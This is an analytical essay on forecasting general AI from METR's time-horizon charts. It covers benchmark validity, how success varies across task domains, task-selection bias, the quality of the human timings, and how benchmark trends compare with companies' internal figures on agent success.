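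A made-up example shows how steady progress could have this effect. Suppose people's log-odds of success are 2 − 0.1 × log₂(t), and the machine's are 4 − 0.5 × log₂(t), with t in minutes. The two lines meet where log₂(t) is 5, at 32 minutes. The machine does better on tasks shorter than that, and people do better on longer ones. If the machine then improves on long tasks in equal steps, so that the 0.5 falls to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the meeting point moves to 102 minutes, then 17 hours, then more than 17,000 hours. At 0.1 the lines are parallel and never meet, so the machine is ahead at every length. The machine improves steadily throughout, but the meeting point moves much further in the later steps because the machine's log-odds are by then falling with task length almost as slowly as people's.

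In the same example, the people's own log-odds of success reach zero, a 50% chance, at 2²⁰ minutes, or about 17,500 hours. A machine that exactly matched them would have a 50% horizon of that length, which ordinary exponential growth would eventually reach. So METR's measure may have a finite target, the task length at which people themselves succeed half the time, but nobody knows what that length is. METR's original timings stopped people at eight hours, so they can't show where human success falls to half on tasks of a month or a year. The definition of general AI might also allow a finite target, since "nearly all" cognitive work might exclude a few decade-long projects.

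Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. If the doubling time shrank by a fifth every calendar year, the horizon would still be finite on any date. For the horizon to become infinite by a particular date, the doublings have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. This happens if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 3.6 months, all of them together take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months.

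The evidence for faster-than-exponential growth is mixed. Doubling times have shortened from seven months over the long run to 3.6 now, but the data so far fit a single change of pace, when developers scaled up reinforcement learning, about as well as they fit continuing acceleration. When METR compared curves on the data from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a fixed date. One published forecast of faster-than-exponential growth, in the AI 2027 scenario, has also been too high. It put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, according to a comment in tdo's thread. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

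One failed projection does not rule out the others, and measurements over the next few months will hardly help to choose between them. From a doubling time of 3.6 months, the next two doublings take 7.2 months at a constant pace, 7.0 if each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, and 6.8 if each is 10% shorter. These totals differ by less than two weeks, far less than the error in any horizon METR has measured. Yet the horizon never becomes infinite at a constant pace, while it does so in November 2032 with the 5% reduction and in November 2029 with the 10% reduction.

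## Testing whether the measure stands for general ability

A measure has construct validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Suppose a school tests arithmetic with word problems in English, and a child who has just arrived from Brazil gets a low score. The marking is accurate and the child would get the same score next week, but for this child the test measures English. A teacher who uses the score to choose pupils for an advanced mathematics class will make a mistake.

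Psychologists check this in two ways. Scores on a valid arithmetic test should agree closely with scores on other arithmetic tests, and less closely with scores on reading tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge often failed the second check, because their rankings of models matched those from benchmarks with a different label about as closely as those from benchmarks with the same label. One version of a social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

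If tests with different names rank models in nearly the same order, a forecaster may be able to infer a lot about the others from one. But abilities can rise together without having much to do with each other. Among children aged 4 to 14, those with bigger feet know more words, because feet and vocabularies grow with age. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for a similar effect on a leaderboard of 12 benchmarks, using the 96 model configurations with scores on all of them. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single common factor accounted for about 75% of the variation the benchmarks shared. When Zhu removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts, that share fell to about 60%. So a shared trend over time seems to explain only a small part of the common factor, though 96 configurations are too few to measure the drop precisely.

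METR's time horizon is expressed in hours of human work, so it needs a further check. A horizon of 40 hours is informative only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.

### Longer tasks that are hardly any harder

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested that assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, f:

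log-odds(success) = α − β × f(log₂(t))

Here α is an AI's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. The curve can bend anywhere but can't go down, and f and β are the same for every AI. A fuller version of the formula lets a task be harder or easier than its length suggests.

Over most of the range, f was close to a straight line, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat. Tasks that took people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them 3 minutes. To check this, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted the curve to about four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The curve was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

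A made-up example shows why equal jumps in the horizon can then mean different things. Suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.1 on the flat stretch and by 0.6 above it. The table gives the chances of success for three AIs, each with a horizon ten times as long as the previous AI's.

| Time horizon | 3-minute task | 30-minute task | 5-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 42% | 9% |
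| 30 minutes | 58% | 50% | 12% |
| 5 hours | 91% | 88% | 50% |

The first tenfold jump raises the AI's chances by 3 to 8 percentage points, and the second by 33 to 38. The two jumps would be the same height on METR's chart because its axis is logarithmic. A horizon on the flat stretch is also hard to measure precisely, because raising success on a given task from 50% to 52.5% doubles the horizon there. Above 30 minutes, doubling the horizon requires raising success from 50% to about 65%.

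The forecasts for tasks that take people a working month or year depend on a part of the curve that Nguyen and Fithian could not observe. Their longest tasks took people about 30 hours, and their data end in May 2026, before METR added longer ones. They warn that the curve could be flat or steep beyond that point. If Cotra is right that most long projects break into pieces of a few weeks, difficulty might rise very little after that, and the horizon could go from a month to several years with only a small improvement in AI. If the curve is steep, the horizon would stall while AI kept improving.

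They also plotted the ability score α without converting it into time. After rescaling, it matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than their own corrected horizons did. This follows from METR's formula, which sets the logarithm of the horizon equal to α/β. If β is about the same for every AI, the logarithm is just the ability score in other units. α also depends on all of the tasks, only some of which are affected by the flat stretch.

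METR's chart may therefore record an ability score for software tasks well, but label it in hours. This supports the steady upward trend but weakens any argument that relies on a particular number of hours. Nguyen and Fithian chose the scale that gave the closest match, so the agreement can't confirm that a 40-hour horizon means 40 hours.

They suggest five questions to ask about any measure that expresses AI ability in a familiar unit. In plain words, they are:

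1. Are the tasks typical of the work we care about?
2. Is one number for each AI's ability and one for each task's difficulty enough to describe the results?
3. Does the unit have the same meaning for every task, and is it measured well?
4. Does the unit predict how hard a task is for AI?
5. Does an equal step in the unit mean an equal step in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

Nguyen and Fithian assume the answer to the first three questions is yes and test only the last two. For METR's software tasks, human time predicts difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, equal steps in human time do not match equal steps in difficulty. In other kinds of work, it can be hard to answer yes even to the fourth question.

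### Time horizons outside software

By spring 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less time. In the Epoch AI essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) gives three reasons: horizons depend heavily on the kind of task, many jobs need far more than 50% reliability, and real tasks are connected to other tasks and to knowledge that the AI lacks.

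Ho's example of the first reason, OSWorld, allows a rough test. OSWorld is a benchmark of simple tasks on a computer screen, such as changing a setting, which took people a median of 112 seconds. A model with a one-hour horizon and a typical slope for METR's tasks should succeed at about 95% of two-minute tasks. The best system on OSWorld at the time completed a little over 40%. People completed only about 73%, so the benchmark is harder than it looks, but the software horizon still predicted performance on it very poorly.

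Chess would have misled a forecaster in the other direction. Ho cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s had horizons of hours or days. The calculation used a speculative link between chess ratings and human time, but whatever the correct link is, those programs were not useful for an hour of office work.

The third reason is that an AI can have the skill for a task but lack the information. To answer an email about a job, it has to know whether Ho wants the job and when he is free. To follow up on a meeting, it has to know what people said there. Recording everyone's conversations is harder than giving an AI access to a calendar. METR's instructions contain the information needed for each task, so its horizon is weak evidence of how well an AI would do work that depends on information it hasn't been given.

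In a comment on the essay, METR's Thomas Kwa broadly agreed about the kinds of task. He predicted that AI would find work closer to real economic value harder by a constant factor, but would improve at it at a similar rate. In July 2025 Kwa and Vincent Cheng published a wider comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* They estimated horizons from existing scores on nine benchmarks, sometimes using only rough estimates of how long the tasks take people.

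Results on mathematics contests, science questions and competitive programming resembled METR's own, with horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes that doubled every two to six months. In visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. At four months per doubling, that gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings put computer use about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks were part of the cause, since OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to them.

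Kwa predicted a constant factor, which fits computer use but not self-driving. Using a different method, he and Cheng found that Tesla's system took about 20 months per doubling. At that rate, closing a gap of 40 to 100 times would take 9 to 11 years, by which time the leading fields would have moved much further ahead. When rates differ, the delay to general AI grows with the distance to the target, instead of staying fixed as it would with a constant gap.

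For some tasks, a horizon is meaningless. On a benchmark of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos shorter than two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would not fall to 50% until the videos were over 1,000 minutes long. That would not show that the model could do 1,000 minutes of work, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video, and a person can skip through the video to find the answer.

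Price predicted success no better than video length did. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. That is surprising because these are software tasks, and one would expect the price to reflect how many hours a programmer needs.

Kwa and Cheng therefore exclude a benchmark from their horizon calculations if doubling the time a task takes humans lowers the log-odds of success by less than 0.25 for most models. On METR's own tasks, the average drop is about 0.6.

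### Thousands of tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest test on ordinary work falls well below that minimum. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took 6,648 job tasks from the US Department of Labor's list. They wrote up to two concrete examples of each and had 41 language models produce answers. Workers with experience of the task then gave over 60,000 ratings from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without editing it. The models reached that level 60% of the time, reached the quality of an average worker 50% of the time, and exceeded it 27% of the time.

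Longer tasks from ordinary jobs were only slightly harder. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of an acceptable answer by 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. The same analysis of METR's data gave a drop of 1.08, which would lower 60% to 34%. Per doubling of human time, the slope for ordinary jobs is only 0.08, about a third of Kwa and Cheng's minimum.

The slope also varied by occupation. It was 0.39 for personal care and service, 0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in about half of the 22 job families, including legal work. As far as the data show, a two-day legal task was no harder for the models than a one-hour one. Yet legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family, at 50%, so something other than length evidently made its tasks hard.

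A doubling time can be very misleading when task length has so little effect on success. From the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. The researchers estimate that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a more than 40-fold increase over the same period. Both figures describe the same improvement. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate because, when success barely falls as tasks get longer, even a trivial improvement would produce a very short doubling time.

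The researchers considered whether the flat slope was a mistake. Workers may misjudge how long a task takes, which would hide a steeper slope, but their typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. The very short tasks in METR's data could also contribute to the difference, but removing them lowered METR's slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. A more likely cause is the type of task. Each task had to fit into a single prompt, with no files to open, software to operate or colleagues to consult, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. These limits exclude much of what makes a long project difficult. A good 700-word answer to a week-long task may also be just a summary of the work.

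The study gives some support to the view that progress in one field signals progress in others. Newer models did better by similar amounts at almost every task length and in most job families. The researchers project that if the trend continues, success rates will reach 88% to 97% by 2030 at the minimum acceptable quality, which they regard as a fast scenario. But this broad improvement shows up in the success rates, and the software horizon would not have predicted how well models do legal work or which legal tasks they fail.

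### A ranking without distances

Even a reliable ranking doesn't show how far apart the ranked things are. If we know only that three runners came first, second and third, we can't tell whether they finished a second or a minute apart. Similarly, a higher benchmark score usually means a better model, but going from 40% to 50% may take a much larger or smaller gain in ability than going from 80% to 90%. To say how fast AI is improving, or whether it is speeding up, we need a scale on which every step stands for the same amount of ability, and nobody has found one.

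Each additional hour in a model's time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability, even though every hour is equally long. By METR's revised figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.9 hours, and Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had one of 12 hours. In hours, that single update was a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. It is more believable to describe the update as 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5, but an axis of doublings turns the exponential curve into a straight line.

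Seismologists have a similar choice with earthquakes. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the same series of earthquakes can appear to grow steadily in magnitude and explosively in energy. Seismologists can say which quantity they mean because both have physical definitions. "AI capability" has no such definition. An ability score like Nguyen and Fithian's has equal steps in the sense that each step changes the log-odds of success on every task by the same amount. But success on test questions may not rise in proportion to what people mean by ability.

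This problem does little harm to a modest forecast, such as when AI will complete software tasks that take a person a month. That forecast only needs the trend to stay straight on the chosen axis, whatever the axis means. The problem is serious for claims that progress has accelerated or that AI is halfway to general AI. Rapid growth in hours may show only that models had reached a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

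Kwa acknowledges most of these limits. He is a lead author of the original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). In January 2026 he wrote a note for METR because he thought many readers were drawing conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He put another Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also noted that METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves other people. It is therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job by itself or would need the feedback a manager gives an employee.

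The same note shows how much the choice of axis can matter. In the AI Futures timelines model, one setting determines how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. According to Kwa, changing this setting can move the predicted date of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing its value.

Kwa defends the slope of the trend, not the horizon of any one model. METR's tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so even a large error has little effect on the slope. Suppose METR judged the shortest tasks correctly but put the longest at twice their true length. The true range would be 12.3 doublings, and a measured doubling time of 7 months should have been about 7.6. The slope also hardly depends on whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Kwa concedes one weakness, which his colleague Tom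 Cunningham pointed out. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

Ho also thought the doubling time was more meaningful than the level. Their argument is convincing for software, where measurement errors mostly cancel out. It doesn't show that other abilities improve at the same rate, and Kwa and Cheng's own doubling times ranged from about 3 months for contest mathematics to 20 months for self-driving. It also doesn't help if difficulty rises unevenly beyond the longest tasks METR has tested.

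### Predicting success in a new field

A measure would stand for general ability if it predicted how well models do on new tasks in fields not used to build it. The forecaster should write down the predictions beforehand and compare their accuracy with that of a simple alternative, such as guessing from a model's release date. Newer models are better at almost everything, so the measure is useful only if it predicts performance better than the release date does.

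METR's horizon does well on an easier version of this test. In an analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted each model's results on the missing family. The most accurate formula he tried used the same slope for every model, so models differed only in one ability number. This supports answering yes to Nguyen and Fithian's second question, but all the tasks came from software and related research.

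Zhu's study comes closer. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools, and Zhu predicted each of the four from the other 11. A model's average score on those 11 was a good predictor, explaining 77% of the variation, compared with 46% for its release date and size. Summarizing each model with three scores instead of one raised the figure to 81%. But the 11 always included the other three benchmarks of this kind, and Zhu did not try the harder test of leaving out all four at once.

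A model's abilities can be described with a profile instead of a single score. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates each task by how much it requires of several abilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and rates each model on the same abilities. With 15 models and 63 tasks, these profiles predicted success on individual questions better than the rival methods did, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. If profiles keep predicting better in new fields, a forecaster would need to know which abilities a job requires before using any curve to predict when that job will be automated.

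Another approach tries to keep human time as the common unit. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates task difficulty from AI models' results, then uses a known relationship between difficulty and human time to predict how long people would take. This could save the expense of timing people on every new benchmark. But it can't make the horizon a useful measure where human time and difficulty are barely related, as in most of the jobs Mertens and colleagues studied.

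The most demanding test would use work that today's benchmarks mostly leave out. Kwa and Cheng note that management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and that their benchmarks test hardly any of the main skills of either. A forecaster who believes that software horizons track general ability could predict now how well next year's models will handle a week of a manager's work, and have experienced managers judge the results.

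## How the choice of tasks biases the date

A curve can accurately track progress on a task and still give the wrong date for general AI if someone chose that task because machines were getting good at it. A simple calculation shows roughly how large this error can be.

### The first task and the last

Suppose general AI requires human parity at 20 tasks, and the wait for each is random, with an average of 10 years. The waits follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of reaching parity at a task in the coming year is always about 10%, however long people have waited already. The waits are also independent, so reaching parity at one task doesn't make parity more likely at the others.

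With 20 tasks outstanding, the first takes an average of 10/20 years, or six months. The next takes another 10/19 years, and so on, until the last one takes 10 years by itself. The average wait for all 20 is:

10 × (1/20 + 1/19 + … + 1/2 + 1/1) ≈ 36 years

In this example, AI reaches human parity on the first of the 20 tasks after six months, and that result makes the headlines. General AI requires parity on nearly all of them, and parity on even 18 takes about 21 years. The tasks are equally difficult, so luck determines which comes first. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which widens the gap between the first result and general AI.

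Choosing the task after it reaches parity also weakens the evidence. Suppose a task takes 2 years on average to reach parity if general AI is near, and 10 years if it is not. The chance that a task named in advance reaches parity within a year is then 39% if general AI is near and 10% if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 4. The chance that at least one of the 20 tasks does so is almost 100% if general AI is near and 86% if it is not, a ratio of less than 1.2. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability that general AI is near should raise it to about 51% if the task was named in advance, but only to 22% if it was chosen afterwards, although the news may be about the same task. Counting how many of the 20 tasks reach parity within the year would recover much of the lost information, since the expected number is about eight if general AI is near and about two if it is not.

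Independence is an extreme assumption, because more computing power and better training methods improve many abilities at once. To allow for that, we can divide each wait into a part that all 20 tasks share and a part specific to that task. In the table, the average wait for each task stays at 10 years. All figures except the correlations are averages in years.

| Shared part | Own part | Correlation between waits | First task | 18th task | Last task |
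|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 21.0 | 36.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 23.0 |
| 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With perfect correlation the gap vanishes, and parity at one task means parity at all of them. How strong a signal one task gives therefore depends on how far abilities rise together. The correlation has to be very high, though, since even 0.9 leaves almost nine years between the first task and the last. (The correlation of 0.79 that Zhu found between benchmarks can't go in this table, because it compares models' scores and not the dates at which tasks reach parity.)

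The gap vanishes in the last row only because every task has the same average wait. If one ability always trails another by two years, as computer use seemed to trail software, the gap remains, but a forecaster can correct for it by adding two years. Unpredictable gaps are a bigger problem. METR expects the date when AI automates AI research, or the wider economy, to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated, but it had data on very few of the skills in which AI improves slowly.

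### How tasks get onto the chart

Thomas Kwa acknowledges in a note for METR (2026) that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. This is reasonable, because developers can't compare models using a test on which they all score zero. But the resulting benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that experts expected machines to master soon. When machines do master them, we learn that the experts predicted well, but we learn much less about the tasks they left out.

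Some test designers have built visual puzzles specifically to be harder for AI than for people. These puzzles make machines look further behind than they are on ordinary work.

A computer can score most benchmark tasks, which makes similar tasks useful for reinforcement learning. Kwa points out that to make scorable tasks that don't overstate the models' abilities at all, METR would need to build more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

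Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests how the choice of tasks could distort a trend. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index that combines benchmarks of many kinds. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on these three measures.

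The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It too is a programming test that a computer scores, so ease of scoring can't fully explain why the other three accelerated. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not focused on training models for these conditions. The evidence is weak, because WeirdML had only about a year of results before reasoning models appeared. Still, a forecaster who saw only the other three measures would have had no reason to suspect that the acceleration might be limited to what developers were training models for.

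METR has begun to correct this selection by adding the judgement tasks described earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

People also stop reporting saturated benchmarks and pay little attention to those on which scores hardly move, which leaves the benchmarks on which scores are climbing. METR's comparison of nine benchmarks required public scores for many leading models and an estimate of how long the tasks take humans, and it left out benchmarks on which that time barely predicted success. These rules are reasonable, but METR's finding that progress was not clearly slower than exponential in any field it examined can't cover fields where nobody publishes scores.

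Finally, the forecaster chooses among the remaining curves, which can make the predicted date too early even if the forecaster is honest. Suppose nine curves all have a true doubling time of six months, and measurement error typically shifts each estimate by 20%. The shortest of the nine estimates will be about 4.2 months on average. If the target is five doublings away, a forecaster who uses that curve predicts 21 months instead of 30.

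Real differences between fields matter even more. Five doublings of the time horizon take 15 months at the pace METR found for contest mathematics, but more than eight years at the pace it found for Tesla's self-driving system. The post *METR Time Horizons* suggests a median wait of three years for general AI, based on the faster growth in METR's revised software curve. A forecaster using the self-driving curve would very likely have estimated a longer wait.

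### Fourteen tasks

In December 2025 a writer using the name shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that a company could raise its horizon on METR's chart, perhaps without meaning to, by training on problems similar to METR's tasks. During that year the best models' horizons had grown from about one hour to four or five, but METR's data included only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours. Most tasks in roughly that range were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and METR had published descriptions of the pool it drew them from.

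Companies had other reasons to train models in these skills, and the post does not accuse anyone of cheating. The problem for shash42 was that a chart of the skills companies are working on hardest may not represent other skills.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much a few tasks could affect a model's measured time horizon. The model succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, yet METR's formula gave it a horizon of only 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks that took two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and shash42 suspected that Anthropic had been wary of training the model in hacking. If so, that caution lowered a number that people were reading as a measure of general progress.

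shash42 also argued that METR's logistic formula made an exponential trend almost inevitable. This part did not survive the comments. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a cruder one and still got an exponential trend, and another reader got a similar trend without assuming any particular curve. shash42 then moved towards the view that the formula didn't matter, but still worried that the topics matched the companies' priorities. One of the original study's authors disagreed with some of the post, but put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of his own list of reasons why people overrate the time horizon.

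In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR recalculated models' horizons without the 34 of the 228 tasks that are publicly available. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to a little over 7, almost entirely because the removed tasks included a handful of AI research tasks at which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at tasks that involve optimising something, and that the result shows how much a few tasks can matter. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in either direction.

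A fall from 12 hours to 7 is about three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months at the latest pace. So luck or training on a few software tasks can change which of two models looks better without moving a forecast date much. The training would matter more if each new model had more of it than the last, because that would make the whole curve steeper.

### The people METR timed

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that METR's chart gives almost no information about when AI might replace large numbers of workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself listed several ways they differ from real work. The AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, a single mistake rarely ruins the task, resources are seldom short, and little changes unless the AI changes it. METR's researchers also scored tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", and on the messier half no model succeeded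 more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks there is a strong case that this should have been the headline result.

That figure comes from the original study, whose best model had a horizon of less than an hour, so it is a poor guide to what models can do now. The study also found that models were improving at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. But even the messy tasks were scored automatically and involved no colleagues, so the comparison doesn't measure how fast AI is improving at work that is done with other people and can't be scored automatically.

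Witkin's other main objection is to the human timings. Most of the tasks came from a set called HCAST, and Witkin estimates that about three people completed each of those. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, with bonuses for success and for being the fastest, and Witkin argues that hourly pay rewarded slow work. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone on $75 an hour earns another $75 by taking an hour longer, while the fastest person gets a bonus of $300. Someone who doesn't expect to be the fastest could therefore earn more by slowing down, unless they could spend the extra hour on another paid task.

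There is better evidence that the human completion times were too long. When METR timed people on problems from its own software, the engineers who maintained that software were 5 to 18 times as fast as the outsiders METR had hired. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

If all the timings were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, but Witkin argues that the error probably varies. An expert may save little time on a very short task and a great deal on a long one, so more accurate timings would narrow the range of task lengths and increase the doubling time. If the shortest times were right and the longest were 5 to 18 times too long, METR's original tasks would cover only 9 to 11 doublings instead of 13.3, and a measured doubling time of 7 months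 should have been between 8.5 and 10. Progress would then be substantially slower than measured, but still exponential.

Witkin also expected the uncertainty in the human times to be enormous, and METR's published error margins left that uncertainty out. When ErnestScribbler included it, the margins for individual horizons grew by only 14%. But that calculation can't correct for whom METR chose to time, so Witkin's complaint about the sample still stands.

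A third problem is that models may have seen the answers in training, though METR's evidence on this is fairly reassuring. Witkin estimated that up to two-thirds of the HCAST tasks in the original study carried some risk of this. Barry's test without the public tasks suggests the effect on most horizons is small, although solutions to some of the other tasks may also be online.

### Do other task sets confirm the trend?

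A reader on Transformer, which published Witkin's article, objected that METR had found similar exponential trends on other task sets, so the chart must contain some useful information. Witkin replied that the evidence should not change anyone's beliefs at all. He argued that the other sets share the same faults, because researchers often guessed how long the tasks take people, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and the companies train hard for all of them.

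The agreement between fields is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa, for example, estimated the times for contest mathematics from how long test-takers should allow for each question. If companies train models intensively in mathematics and programming, similar growth in both shows that the training works in those fields, but not that nursing or management will follow. METR's only curve that didn't come from a benchmark, for Tesla's self-driving system, was also the slowest. One case can't establish a pattern, but this is the result one would expect if benchmarks favour fields where progress is fast.

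The chart still justifies some update. Shared faults could make several curves too steep, but they can't easily explain why models went from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take them days. Witkin accepts that the chart is decent evidence that AI is improving at software engineering, but objects that it can't show how fast. The calculation above suggests that it can, at least roughly. How much we can infer from the chart about other work depends on the correlation in the table, which none of these task sets was designed to measure.

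### How to check a forecast for selection

A reader can list the work that the forecast's target requires before looking at which tasks the curve covers, then mark what is missing. METR's list of how its tasks differ from real work can help. If most jobs on the reader's list involve persuading colleagues or avoiding even one serious mistake, and no task behind the curve does, the forecast rests on an untested assumption that those abilities will improve as fast as the ones tested.

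How much a curve tells us also depends on when the forecaster chose it, and from how many. Translated announced its forecast after finding that its editing times had fallen in a straight line, so people heard about the line partly because it was straight. Results that arrive after the curve is chosen are a fairer test. METR published its chart in March 2025 and has kept adding to it, so the growth since then is better evidence of a trend than the growth before, even though METR has changed some of the tasks.

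The last step is to look for the slowest curve that the target depends on. Tesla's self-driving curve may matter to a forecast about the whole economy, but it has little to do with when AI can speed up AI research. For that question, a more relevant choice is a slower curve, such as the one Naam (2026) draws from work inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Measurement error can make a curve look like the slowest of many, just as it can make one look like the fastest, so the slowest curve deserves more weight if there was already a reason to expect slow progress, such as work that is hard to score or a lack of training data.

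## Comparing benchmark trends with results on real work

A forecaster can test now whether a benchmark trend applies to ordinary work, by comparing the success rates it implies for tasks of a given length with the rates that companies using AI agents have begun to publish. According to METR's November update, recent models have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours. If success declines with task length as it typically does on METR's tasks, such a model should complete 91% of tasks that take a person just under three hours and 84% of tasks that take just under six.

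OpenAI's researchers get much less than that from their agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour ones without human intervention. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

Agents therefore fall far short of the prediction from the benchmark trend, but their success rates at least doubled in seven months. If this gap stays constant, it would only delay the forecast date, as with computer use, but if it grows, the benchmark trend can't predict a date for real work.

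### How the companies measured their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, explains the basic method. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects.

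OpenAI updated the method for the November figures and warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If tasks within each time band also became harder, the figures understate the improvement, but they overstate it if researchers instead learned which tasks agents do well.

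Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. On METR's tasks, making a task about 16 times as long would lower the success rate by that much.

Internal figures in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon point to an even shorter horizon than OpenAI's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while people remain involved.

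### Naam's comparison

Naam compared both companies' figures with benchmark horizons at 80% success. He calculated the benchmark horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, into METR time horizons. For models matched to those in the companies' data, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's horizon was 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's.

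Naam also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the most capable AI as of 1 September. This is 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times his estimate of Google's, which puts them at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. The matched benchmark horizons would then be a little over six hours.

OpenAI's two October success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. The check assumes that every task is as long as the geometric midpoint of its band, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The log-odds of success are −0.16 and −0.62, so they fall by 0.46 when task length doubles. An 80% success rate requires log-odds of 1.39. If the same trend holds for shorter tasks, reaching that rate takes 3.4 halvings from 2.8 hours, which gives a task length of about 16 minutes.

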